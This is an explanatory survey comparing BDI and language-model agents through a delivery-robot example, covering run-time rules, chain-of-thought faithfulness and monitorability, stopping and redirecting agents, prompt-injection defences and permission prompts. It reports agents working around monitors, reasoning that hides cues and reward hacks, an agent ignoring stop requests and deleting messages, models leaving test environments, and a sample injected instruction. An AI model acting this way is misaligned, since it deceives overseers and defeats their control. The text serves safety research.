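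*AgentSpec* (2025) is a language for such rules. A rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response, much like a BDI plan. In plain words, a rule for the delivery robot could be:

```
before   hand_over(parcel)
if       the scanned door sign doesn't match the request
then     stop and report
```

Other responses include running a different action and having the model examine its own plan. Checking the conditions took an average of 2.83 milliseconds for agents that write code, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for household agents, whose runs averaged 9.82 seconds. A response that calls a language model takes much longer than a check.

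If every action has to pass through the harness and the scanner works, this robot can't hand over a parcel at a door with the wrong sign. An engineer could prove this the way AJPF proves properties of a BDI agent, by treating the language model as part of the environment and assuming it might request any action. The guarantee covers only what the rule mentions, which is calls to `hand_over`, so the robot could still leave the parcel on the floor outside the wrong door.

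That gap is one reason blocking bad actions may not produce good results. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour. In a study of household agents, run-time monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. In another, on τ-bench, the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. The evidence for it comes from one study, and they give the lowest certainty rating to seven of their nine main findings, most of which rest on one or two studies. The effect could be much larger or smaller for other agents and rules.

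Some rules set the order of actions, for example that an agent must check a customer's identity before opening an account. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, which applies these rules while the model is writing a tool call, so that the finished call complies with them. This avoids repeated attempts in which the model makes a forbidden request, gets an error and tries again.

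Most rule systems still don't keep track of the task. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) criticizes AgentSpec and several others for this. People write these systems' rules in advance, and the rules stay the same throughout the task. In the notation used for the satellite, a rule can enforce □¬bad but can't bring about ◇good. A robot that forgets the parcel and stands still breaks no rule about where to hand it over. The paper's own system builds its rules from the conversation and updates them as the task proceeds.

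Someone also has to write the rules correctly, because a harness that perfectly enforces an incorrect rule gives false assurance. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning.

*MetaAct* (2026) tries to replace handwritten rules with rules built from an agent's own failures and tested on recorded runs. It chooses from six types of rule, one of which stops the agent from repeating an action that has just had no effect. This would keep the robot from driving at the same barrier twice. Another type forbids returning to a place the agent has visited since a certain action. This could save time in a search, but a rule that fits past failures may block the right action in a new situation. For example, this one could prevent the delivery robot from returning to the junction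 to reach the west corridor.

### When a language model supplies the beliefs or plans

Bădică and colleagues describe using language models in BDI systems to draw beliefs from ordinary text and to write or adapt plans. A proof can still hold when a model supplies the beliefs. Suppose a model reads the front desk's messages and can only add or remove the belief `closed(east)`. If AJPF has already explored both possibilities at every point where a message could arrive, the proof holds even when the model misreads a message.

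The link between beliefs and facts changes, because the engineer can no longer assume that the sensors work and needs an estimate of how often the model reads messages correctly. Dennis and colleagues hoped to prove statements that include such estimates. In their example, which uses illustrative figures, sensors and actions are each 98% reliable, and the proof would show a 97% chance that the agent never comes to believe it is in a bad state. They had begun to connect AJPF to PRISM, a checker that handles probabilities.

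The proof is harder to preserve in a system like NatBDI, whose beliefs are English sentences, because the checker has no fixed list of beliefs to explore. An engineer could have the checker assume that the language model might accept or reject any plan's condition, which would cover every possible mistake. But the checker would then include runs in which the robot believes that the east corridor is closed and still chooses the east plan, so the property about closed corridors would be false.

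If the model writes plans during the run, as in the Utah system, the program that runs is no longer the one the engineer checked. Dennis and colleagues suggest that agents could check new plans themselves before using them. This could take too long, since their longest satellite check took over an hour and the delivery robot has 18 minutes left when it reaches the barrier, but a simpler property might take seconds to check. The engineer could instead leave the new plans unproved and rely on the rule about door signs, which holds whether a person or a model wrote the plan, as long as every action goes through the harness. The engineer would still need repeated runs to test whether the plan gets the parcel to room 12 by 15:00.

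## Whether the agent's stated reasoning explains its actions

When an agent does something unexpected, the operator needs to know why it did so, to judge whether it will happen again and what to fix. A BDI agent can report the goals, beliefs and plans that its program used to choose the action. A ReAct agent often writes out its reasoning before it acts, but that text may not have determined the action.

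### Two explanations of one action

Suppose the front desk asks the delivery robot why it took the west corridor.

| | BDI robot | ReAct robot |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | I had a goal to reach room 12 so that I could deliver the parcel. I believed the east corridor was closed, and I had no belief that the west one was. | I couldn't get through the east corridor. The map showed a west corridor, and I had 18 minutes left. |
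| Where the answer comes from | The intention stack and belief base when the interpreter chose the west plan | The thought that the model wrote at the barrier, before it drove back to the junction |
| Link to the action | The plan's precondition matched these beliefs, so the interpreter chose it | The thought was in the context when the model wrote the drive command |

The answers sound alike, but an engineer can use the BDI program to work out what the agent would have done with different beliefs. Without `closed(east)`, the west plan's precondition would be false and the interpreter would choose the east plan. The engineer can't work this out from a ReAct thought, because the closure message was also in the context and the model might have driven west whatever its thought had been. The 18 minutes may have made no difference. If the front desk later asks for a reason, the model writes a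 new explanation, which can be plausible but inaccurate.

The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes the usual way to explain a BDI agent's actions. The agent logs its mental states and actions, and a program selects the relevant beliefs and goals from the log. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) defines what to select: desires, beliefs and "valuings" (roughly, preferences between options), each with the time when it applied. The beliefs include those that ruled out an alternative, such as `closed(east)`, which ruled out the east plan.

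An explanation of the robot's route should include times, because without them it would suggest that the robot had chosen a corridor it believed was closed. When the robot first set off along the east corridor, its belief base didn't contain `closed(east)`. A minute after the 14:40 message, that belief was there, and the robot was still driving east.

A complete explanation can be longer than people want. In an example from the same paper, an agent fetches its own card before getting coffee from the kitchen, and the full explanation of why it fetched the card has six parts. A narrower question, such as why the robot went west instead of east, can be answered with just the belief that differs between the two plans. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) examines when a robot should explain itself and what the explanation should include, using a robot model based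 on AgentSpeak and the Jason platform.

Even a complete log doesn't show why a programmer wrote a plan, or whether a missing plan was left out deliberately. It also doesn't show why the robot kept driving after 14:40. The causes described earlier are neither beliefs nor goals, so an engineer has to find them in the code. Nor does the log show whether a belief was justified. A robot that accepted the visitor's false report would truthfully explain that it avoided the west corridor because it believed the corridor was closed.

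### Correcting an agent by editing its thoughts

Yao and colleagues claimed that readable thoughts let a person check the reasoning behind an agent's actions and correct the agent during a run by editing those thoughts. An appendix to their paper gives an example from one game of ALFWorld, the simulated household. The agent failed after writing a thought that contained a made-up statement. When a person deleted that statement and added some hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. Without editing the thoughts, the person might have had to type tens of actions.

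This was a single example, and Yao and colleagues left a systematic study to future work. The edits changed what the agent did next, so the text evidently influenced it. But this doesn't show that the original thoughts gave a full account of the agent's reasons. The hints might also have helped if the person had put them elsewhere in the context.

### Changing the reasoning to see what follows

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer or action. The simplest check is to compare an agent's thoughts with one another and with the results. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) did this for programming agents. In one run, RepairAgent, which used the old model GPT-3.5, wrote that its fix had passed all the tests, then wrote in the next step that the bug was still there. Such a comparison can expose a false thought but can't show whether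 a sensible thought had any effect. To find that out, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, studied an agent that managed files using simple commands. It had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. The agent was sometimes told that a file's lock had changed, but not whether the file was now locked, so it had to work that out from the history. Two small Qwen models broke the rule much less often when they reasoned before each command. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length removed the benefit.

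The researchers then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning within each pair. The table shows how often the agent moved the locked file.

| Reasoning before the command | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 |
| The model's own | 0 | 0 |
| Written for the history in which the file was unlocked | 43 | 41 |

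Given the same reasoning, the models moved the file about as often when it really was unlocked (45 and 41 times), so their actions followed the reasoning even when the history in the context contradicted it. In further pairs, where the file's lock had changed during the run, Qwen3-8B still followed the reasoning, but swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. A result may therefore not hold for other models or kinds of situation.

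The study also suggests a limit on thought editing. When the researchers changed only the statements about the lock, the agent's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The models seem to have followed the conclusion and plan in the text more than the facts that supported them. If someone corrects "the east corridor is open" but leaves "so I'll drive east", the robot may still drive east.

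In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar influence in a grid game where the agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They gave the model gpt-oss-20b one situation with part of its reasoning from another, where it had chosen a different move. On average, the model then gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched this reasoning, and 13% to 16% to the move it had originally chosen in the first situation.

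They also stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through. Where the text explicitly stated a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, typically 523 tokens before the statement. So the text can influence the action and still be a poor guide to when and why the model decided. The last paragraph of the reasoning may be a justification for a choice the model had already made.

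### Planting a cue to see whether the reasoning mentions it

Reasoning can influence an action and still leave out something important. To test for omissions, researchers add a cue that may sway the model, such as a hint at the answer. When the model follows the cue, they check whether its reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites results from 2025 in which the rate of mentioning the cue was as low as 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Those were question-answering tests with the cue in the user's message. An agent could also encounter cues in emails, documents and other text that its tools return.

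Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, compared the two settings in 15 models. In one scenario, the model had to give a view on a county board's vote about resettling refugees. The cue revealed the user's political leanings, either in the user's message or in material that a tool returned, such as emails. The researchers counted how often, when the answer matched those leanings, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it and didn't just mention the user's views.

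In every model, the reasoning recorded this decision less often when the same text came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The rate leaves out answers that ignored the cue, so the researchers also calculated

U = F(1 − R)

In the 15 models, the share of all answers that followed the cue with no record of that decision in the reasoning was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages. For example, if half of all answers follow the cue and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, this share is 20%.

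This also limited how much the reasoning helped another model detect tailored answers. GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts from eight of the models and scored how far each answer had been tailored. Its scores would rank a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the reasoning with the answer added one or two points when the cue was in the user's message, and brought no clear improvement when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, did worse overall but gained two to three points from the reasoning in both settings.

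Asking the models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the gap between the two settings in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models mentioned fewer decisions based on the user's messages in their reasoning. The tests used short exchanges with a tool call written by the researchers, so the figures may differ for an agent that has made many calls of its own.

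For example, if the delivery robot read in a calendar entry that the recipient in room 12 dislikes waiting, it might deliver that parcel before the first-aid kit for that reason, but write only that room 12 is closer. The operator would see a true statement about distance but not the real reason.

Training can lead a model to leave out of its stated reasoning something that influenced its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems that came with a hint that was right 75% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model often followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. Four changes to the training each made it mention the hints much more often.

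### Whether readable reasoning will last

Developers already use written reasoning to look for misbehaviour, so they need to know whether it will remain informative. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue for relying partly on this reasoning and for keeping it informative. They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations.

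Their main argument is based on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. For each token, information passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it down as a token and reads it back, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. People can usually read that text because models learn to write from human language. Many of the most serious harms would probably require long planning, so some of that planning should be visible in the text.

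Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. This tendency has helped researchers catch agents exploiting flaws in their tests, some of which had written "Let's hack" first. But it is weaker evidence of safety, because on an easy task the important reasoning might never appear in the text. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on a hard task, the written reasoning may look harmless while other relevant reasoning stays inside the model.

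Korbak and colleagues warned that developers' own choices could make a model's written reasoning less informative. Reinforcement learning that rewards only results does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Rewarding the reasoning itself, such as for being short or inoffensive, may make it a less accurate record of how the model decides what to do. New architectures may let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how informative the reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They didn't think developers should always preserve this information, since training the reasoning directly might also make models safer.

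Some later results support relying on an agent's stated reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor that could read an agent's reasoning did better than one that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was usually more informative. OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several released models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it still expects that enough training of this kind would cause one.

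Google did find an effect in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. The share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) missing from the model's reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a similar run without this pressure, the share stayed roughly the same. OpenAI's accidents may have involved too little pressure to produce a visible effect.

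The newest models give more cause for concern. According to OpenAI's own report on its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was one of Korbak's co-authors. On 2 December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that, in its pre-release tests, several of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening.

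OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) helps explain the trend. Models that predict text better after their initial training can solve harder problems without written reasoning, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its reasoning contains. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had called the lack of such control reassuring. OpenAI concludes from these indirect measures of monitorability that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

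One change in architecture directly affects the main argument of 2025. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) mentions reports that Astra is a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times. Such a model can complete a longer chain of steps before it has to output any text.

When other training makes a model's reasoning less informative, developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitoring in three models with this kind of damage, and it also helped with undamaged models. This training can strengthen a model's habit of writing down its reasons, but it doesn't restore the need to write them down, so an operator would still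 depend on the habit holding in situations the training didn't cover.

### Reading the model's internal activity

The activity in the model's hidden states may also help explain its actions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating this activity into ordinary text. The translation could reveal something the model used but didn't write down, such as the calendar entry about room 12.

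Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the information caused the action. In the grid game, Okcu and colleagues could predict from the model's internal activity how firmly it favoured one move. But adjusting that activity to produce a particular move succeeded in only 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random adjustment of the same size. Replacing all the targeted activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases. Other adjustments might work better, but changing the written reasoning had a far larger effect.

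Mouseli and Moayedi also found that a language model can act against information that it can report correctly. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 forbidden attempts on log files involved files that the history plainly listed as locked, with no later change. Asked directly about such files, the model almost always answered that they were locked.

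## Stopping, redirecting and restricting an agent

An operator who sees an agent doing the wrong thing may not have time to find out why. The operator can halt the run, change the goal partway through, or limit in advance which actions the agent can take. A sudden halt can cause new problems. If the robot simply switches off in the west corridor when the front desk cancels the delivery at 14:46, the parcel is stuck there and the recipient is still expecting it.

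### Aborting and suspending goals in a BDI agent

*Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes an abort from a failure. A failure starts at a low level, when an action or subgoal doesn't work. The agent still needs the result, so it may try again. An abort starts at a higher level and means the agent no longer needs the result.

The difference matters in the delivery robot's program because Jason has no separate abort operation, and a programmer can cancel a goal by making it fail. If the programmer did this to `reach(room12)`, the retry plan would respond by sending the robot to room 12 again. The programmer would have to make `deliver(parcel, room12)` fail instead.

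Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2008), in *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents*, added a way to put a goal aside, and Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015), in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, combined the two mechanisms. In their terms, an agent that drops a goal just stops working on it, while an agent that aborts a goal also cleans up. Each plan can have an abort-method, a piece of program that does the cleaning up. A plan's abort-method runs only after the plan's active subgoals have finished theirs. For the cancelled delivery, the steps would be:

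1. The agent looks down from the delivery goal to the plan in progress, which is the west plan.
2. It lets the current drive command finish, because the mechanism doesn't interrupt basic actions.
3. It ends the west and retry plans, which have no abort-methods, and drops the goal of reaching room 12 without trying another route.
4. It runs the deliver plan's abort-method, which takes the parcel back to the mailroom, unloads it and tells the front desk.
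5. It drops the delivery goal.

Unless the designer has split the drive into short moves, the robot goes all the way to room 12 before it turns back.

Cleaning up is different from undoing, because if the robot retraced its route, it would return to the barrier in the east corridor. The right clean-up also depends on how far the plan has got. Before loading the parcel, the robot only has to tell the desk. After the handover, it may be best to leave the parcel where it is.

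If the robot has to fetch the first-aid kit, it should suspend the delivery instead. The agent first marks the delivery as inactive and then deals with its subgoals. Suspending a goal can also require action. In an example by Harland and colleagues, an office assistant has asked a manager to clear a paper for publication. When the author puts the paper on hold, the assistant withdraws the request, and when work resumes it sends a new one. Once the reason for the delay has gone, the agent considers whether the suspended goal is still worth pursuing before resuming it, since the person in room 12 may have left.

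Harland and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism with a prototype on the office example, but they did not prove that it always behaves correctly. They assume that clean-up never fails. If clean-up does fail, the agent stops cleaning up, so a robot that can't return to the mailroom would stay in the corridor with the parcel. A programmer can reduce this risk by giving the abort-method its own plans for closed corridors.

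### Stopping a ReAct agent

The harness can end a ReAct agent's run by no longer calling the model or executing its tool calls. This works whatever the model would have written next. The harness may also have to cancel a command already running, such as a long drive.

The loop has no equivalent of an abort-method. The trajectory records that the robot loaded a parcel, but not what to do with the parcel after a cancellation. A person can decide that, or the harness can start a short new run in which the model may only return the parcel and report. A designer could also attach a clean-up step to each tool, so that every successful `load` adds "unload and tell the desk" to a list that the harness keeps.

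Asking the model to stop is less dependable, because the request is just more text in its context. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. In tests, some models have resisted being stopped, and developers have disclosed that agents left their test environments, so a stop control shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation.

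### Changing a ReAct agent's goal

When a user changes a ReAct agent's goal, the old request and the agent's thoughts about how to carry it out stay in the context, so the agent may keep pursuing the old goal.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 web tasks on a forum, a map, a shop, a shop's management system and a code-sharing site. For each task, a model made the original request incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and wrote a message correcting it. The researchers checked that nobody could complete the task correctly without the message. They started each agent on the faulty request and normally sent the message 60% of the way through the run.

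When the message added a missing detail, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 44%, and the weakest of the six models, Mistral Large 3, completed 22%. Without the message, the six models completed 8% to 13%. Most successes came within about ten actions of the message.

These figures show that the agents used the new information, but not how much the interruption lowered their performance. Zou and colleagues report no scores for agents that had the full, correct request from the start, so some failures may be on tasks the agents couldn't have done even without the interruption.

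An old goal can persist outside an agent's context. In one failed run, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from a place called Randyland. The agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the map's "From" box, so its answer was for the wrong journey. A successful agent edited the box and recalculated the route.

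The timing of the message affected two models differently. Opus completed 47% of the tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths through. Sonnet's rate fell from 47% to 42%, a difference of only eight tasks. In another test, the agents received the full request over three messages. Opus completed 42% of the tasks, fewer than with a single added detail, which suggests several corrections are harder to combine than one. None of the messages cancelled a task, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether agents stop when asked.

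### What to keep from the old plan

A change of goal rarely makes all the earlier work useless. If the front desk changes the destination from room 12 to room 14 after the robot has loaded the parcel, only the route and the handover need to change. A BDI robot that aborted the first delivery and adopted a second would take the parcel back to the mailroom, unload it and load it again.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, studied how an agent should decide whether to keep, patch or discard each earlier result. Suppose an agent has searched for hotels, filtered them by location and then filtered them by rating. If the user then asks for hotels near the airport, the location filter is out of date. So is the list of well-rated hotels, although the user's requirement about ratings hasn't changed. A model that looks only at the rating step can't detect this. Chowdhury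 proves that no fixed rule with only this local information can always both avoid outdated results and keep everything that is still valid.

The alternative is to ask the model once what kind of change the user has made. Ordinary software then follows the links between steps and marks everything that depends on the changed requirement. Chowdhury compared the approaches on 1,080 changes to travel-planning tasks, with GPT-4o as the judge. Savings are expressed as a share of the largest possible saving compared with starting again.

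| Approach | Correct results | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 100% | 0% |
| Keep everything | 67% | – |
| Model judges each step | 100% | 44% |
| Model judges the change once | 100% | 90% |

The last row comes from 300 of the changes, reworded to be less explicit. On changes with standard wording, this approach achieved the full saving of 43% compared with starting again.

In a separate test, GPT-5 carried out real tool calls on 120 tasks. It passed 11% when it kept its earlier work and full message history, the same as when it started over. It passed 52% when it kept the work but got a fresh context listing what was done and what remained. The improvement may have come from removing misleading old messages or from the list's clear statement of the new goal, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

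The method needs a record of which requirement each step relied on. It also can't reverse actions that have already affected the world, such as a booking. Chowdhury wrote the changes from templates or had models write them, and real users may describe their changes less clearly.

### When data acts as an instruction

Text that isn't an instruction from the user can also redirect an agent. A language model receives the user's request, web pages, emails and its own thoughts as one sequence of tokens. Labels can mark where each part came from, but no mechanism beyond the model's training enforces them. If a web page contains the sentence "Send the visitor list to this address", the model may follow it as if the user had written it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how such an attack, called prompt injection, can make an agent send out a user's data or take actions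 the user never requested.

A BDI agent separates data from commands more than a ReAct agent does. A message can add a belief, and the belief can trigger a plan, but only one already in the agent's plan library. A visitor can mislead the delivery robot about a corridor, but can't make it send the visitor list if it has no plan for doing so. This protection is weaker if the programmer lets outsiders send the agent goals or plans.

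For language-model agents, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that untrusted text an agent has read must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. According to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of language model, so its designs restrict what the agent can do.

### Fixing the plan before reading

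One such restriction is to write the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. This is plan-then-execute used for security. In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program. Suppose the request is to look up Dana's room in the online staff directory and take her the parcel. The program could be:

```
page = read_page(staff_directory)
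room = extract(page, "Dana's room number")
load(parcel)
reach(room)
hand_over(parcel)
```

A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and carries out the `extract` step. Ordinary software runs the program. If the page contains the sentence about the visitor list, it may mislead the second model, but the program has no step that sends anything. In a ReAct loop, the model that reads the page also chooses the next action.

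The planted text can still change the values the program uses, for example by giving the wrong room number, so CaMeL adds rules about which data each step may use. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proposes comparing such an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. An attack matters if it makes the two behave differently.

An agent with a fixed plan can't follow helpful instructions either. If the directory tells visitors to collect a door code from reception, the program has no step for that. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a common security benchmark, require an agent to change its plan, so designs with fixed plans look better on it than they might in practice. They wrote 60 tasks that all require a change of plan, each with at least one helpful instruction in outside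 text. They combined these tasks with planted instructions to make 560 attack cases. The table shows results for GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting (marks outside text as untrusted) | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard (filters out suspicious text) | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
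| DRIFT (plans first, then checks any changes) | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL (fixed program) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks. DRIFT stopped nearly all the attacks and kept over half of the undefended agent's performance. Meta SecAlign, a Llama model trained to ignore instructions in outside text, completed 55.0% of the tasks when not under attack, and 9.0% of attacks on it succeeded.

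Every one of these tasks requires a change of plan, so they are a worst case for fixed plans. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed a safeguard that a real agent might have.

A fixed plan can include branches for different situations. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planner that does not see the screen writes instructions for using a desktop computer. At each stage, the plan checks what is on the screen, for example whether a cookie notice is in the way, and chooses a prepared branch. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo, and a typical run left about half of a plan's steps unused. On OSWorld, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before every action.

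An attacker can still influence which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and when the agent tried to dismiss the notice, it landed on the attacker's website. They call this branch steering. Similarly, a false "closed" sign could send the delivery robot down the other corridor, even though every step it took was in its plan.

Newer models resist known attacks much better than GPT-4o did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside evaluation of 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models with an automated check on their actions, and the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without that check was 0.09%. For GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the rates were 5.83% with a similar check and 19.03% without one. Anthropic commissioned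 the evaluation, and the testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model. An attacker who adapts to a newer model may do better, whereas a fixed plan provides the same protection even if the model that reads the text is completely fooled.

### Permissions and sandboxes

A harness's permissions typically allow some actions, block others and leave the rest for the user to approve. For example, the delivery robot could be allowed to drive anywhere on its floor, blocked from opening the server room, and required to get approval before using the lift.

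A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the agent can reach only certain files, programs and network addresses. It limits the damage from harmful commands, including ones nobody foresaw. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox also can't prevent the misuse of something it has to allow, so an agent that needs to send email can still send it to the wrong person.

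### How people use approval prompts

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't show whether people read the prompts. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

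The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports involved both). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

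Setting rules in advance might spare users so many prompts. Yan tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed safe actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action.

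| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model refers some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the action came up. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. The study doesn't establish why they approved more. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, and the difference between the second and third groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

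Automated checks make mistakes too. Claude Code's check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't persuade it to approve an action. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having agreed to the action. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user.

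People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This may just be because more of the plans are poor, but reviewing a plan lets the user judge the whole approach at once. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Supervising by interruption works only if the agent can stop safely and accept a correction.

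Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. They recommend that agents make clear which actions are reversible, and that users be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If an operator can reject only single actions, the delivery robot may be refused passage through one fire door and then ask about the next one.
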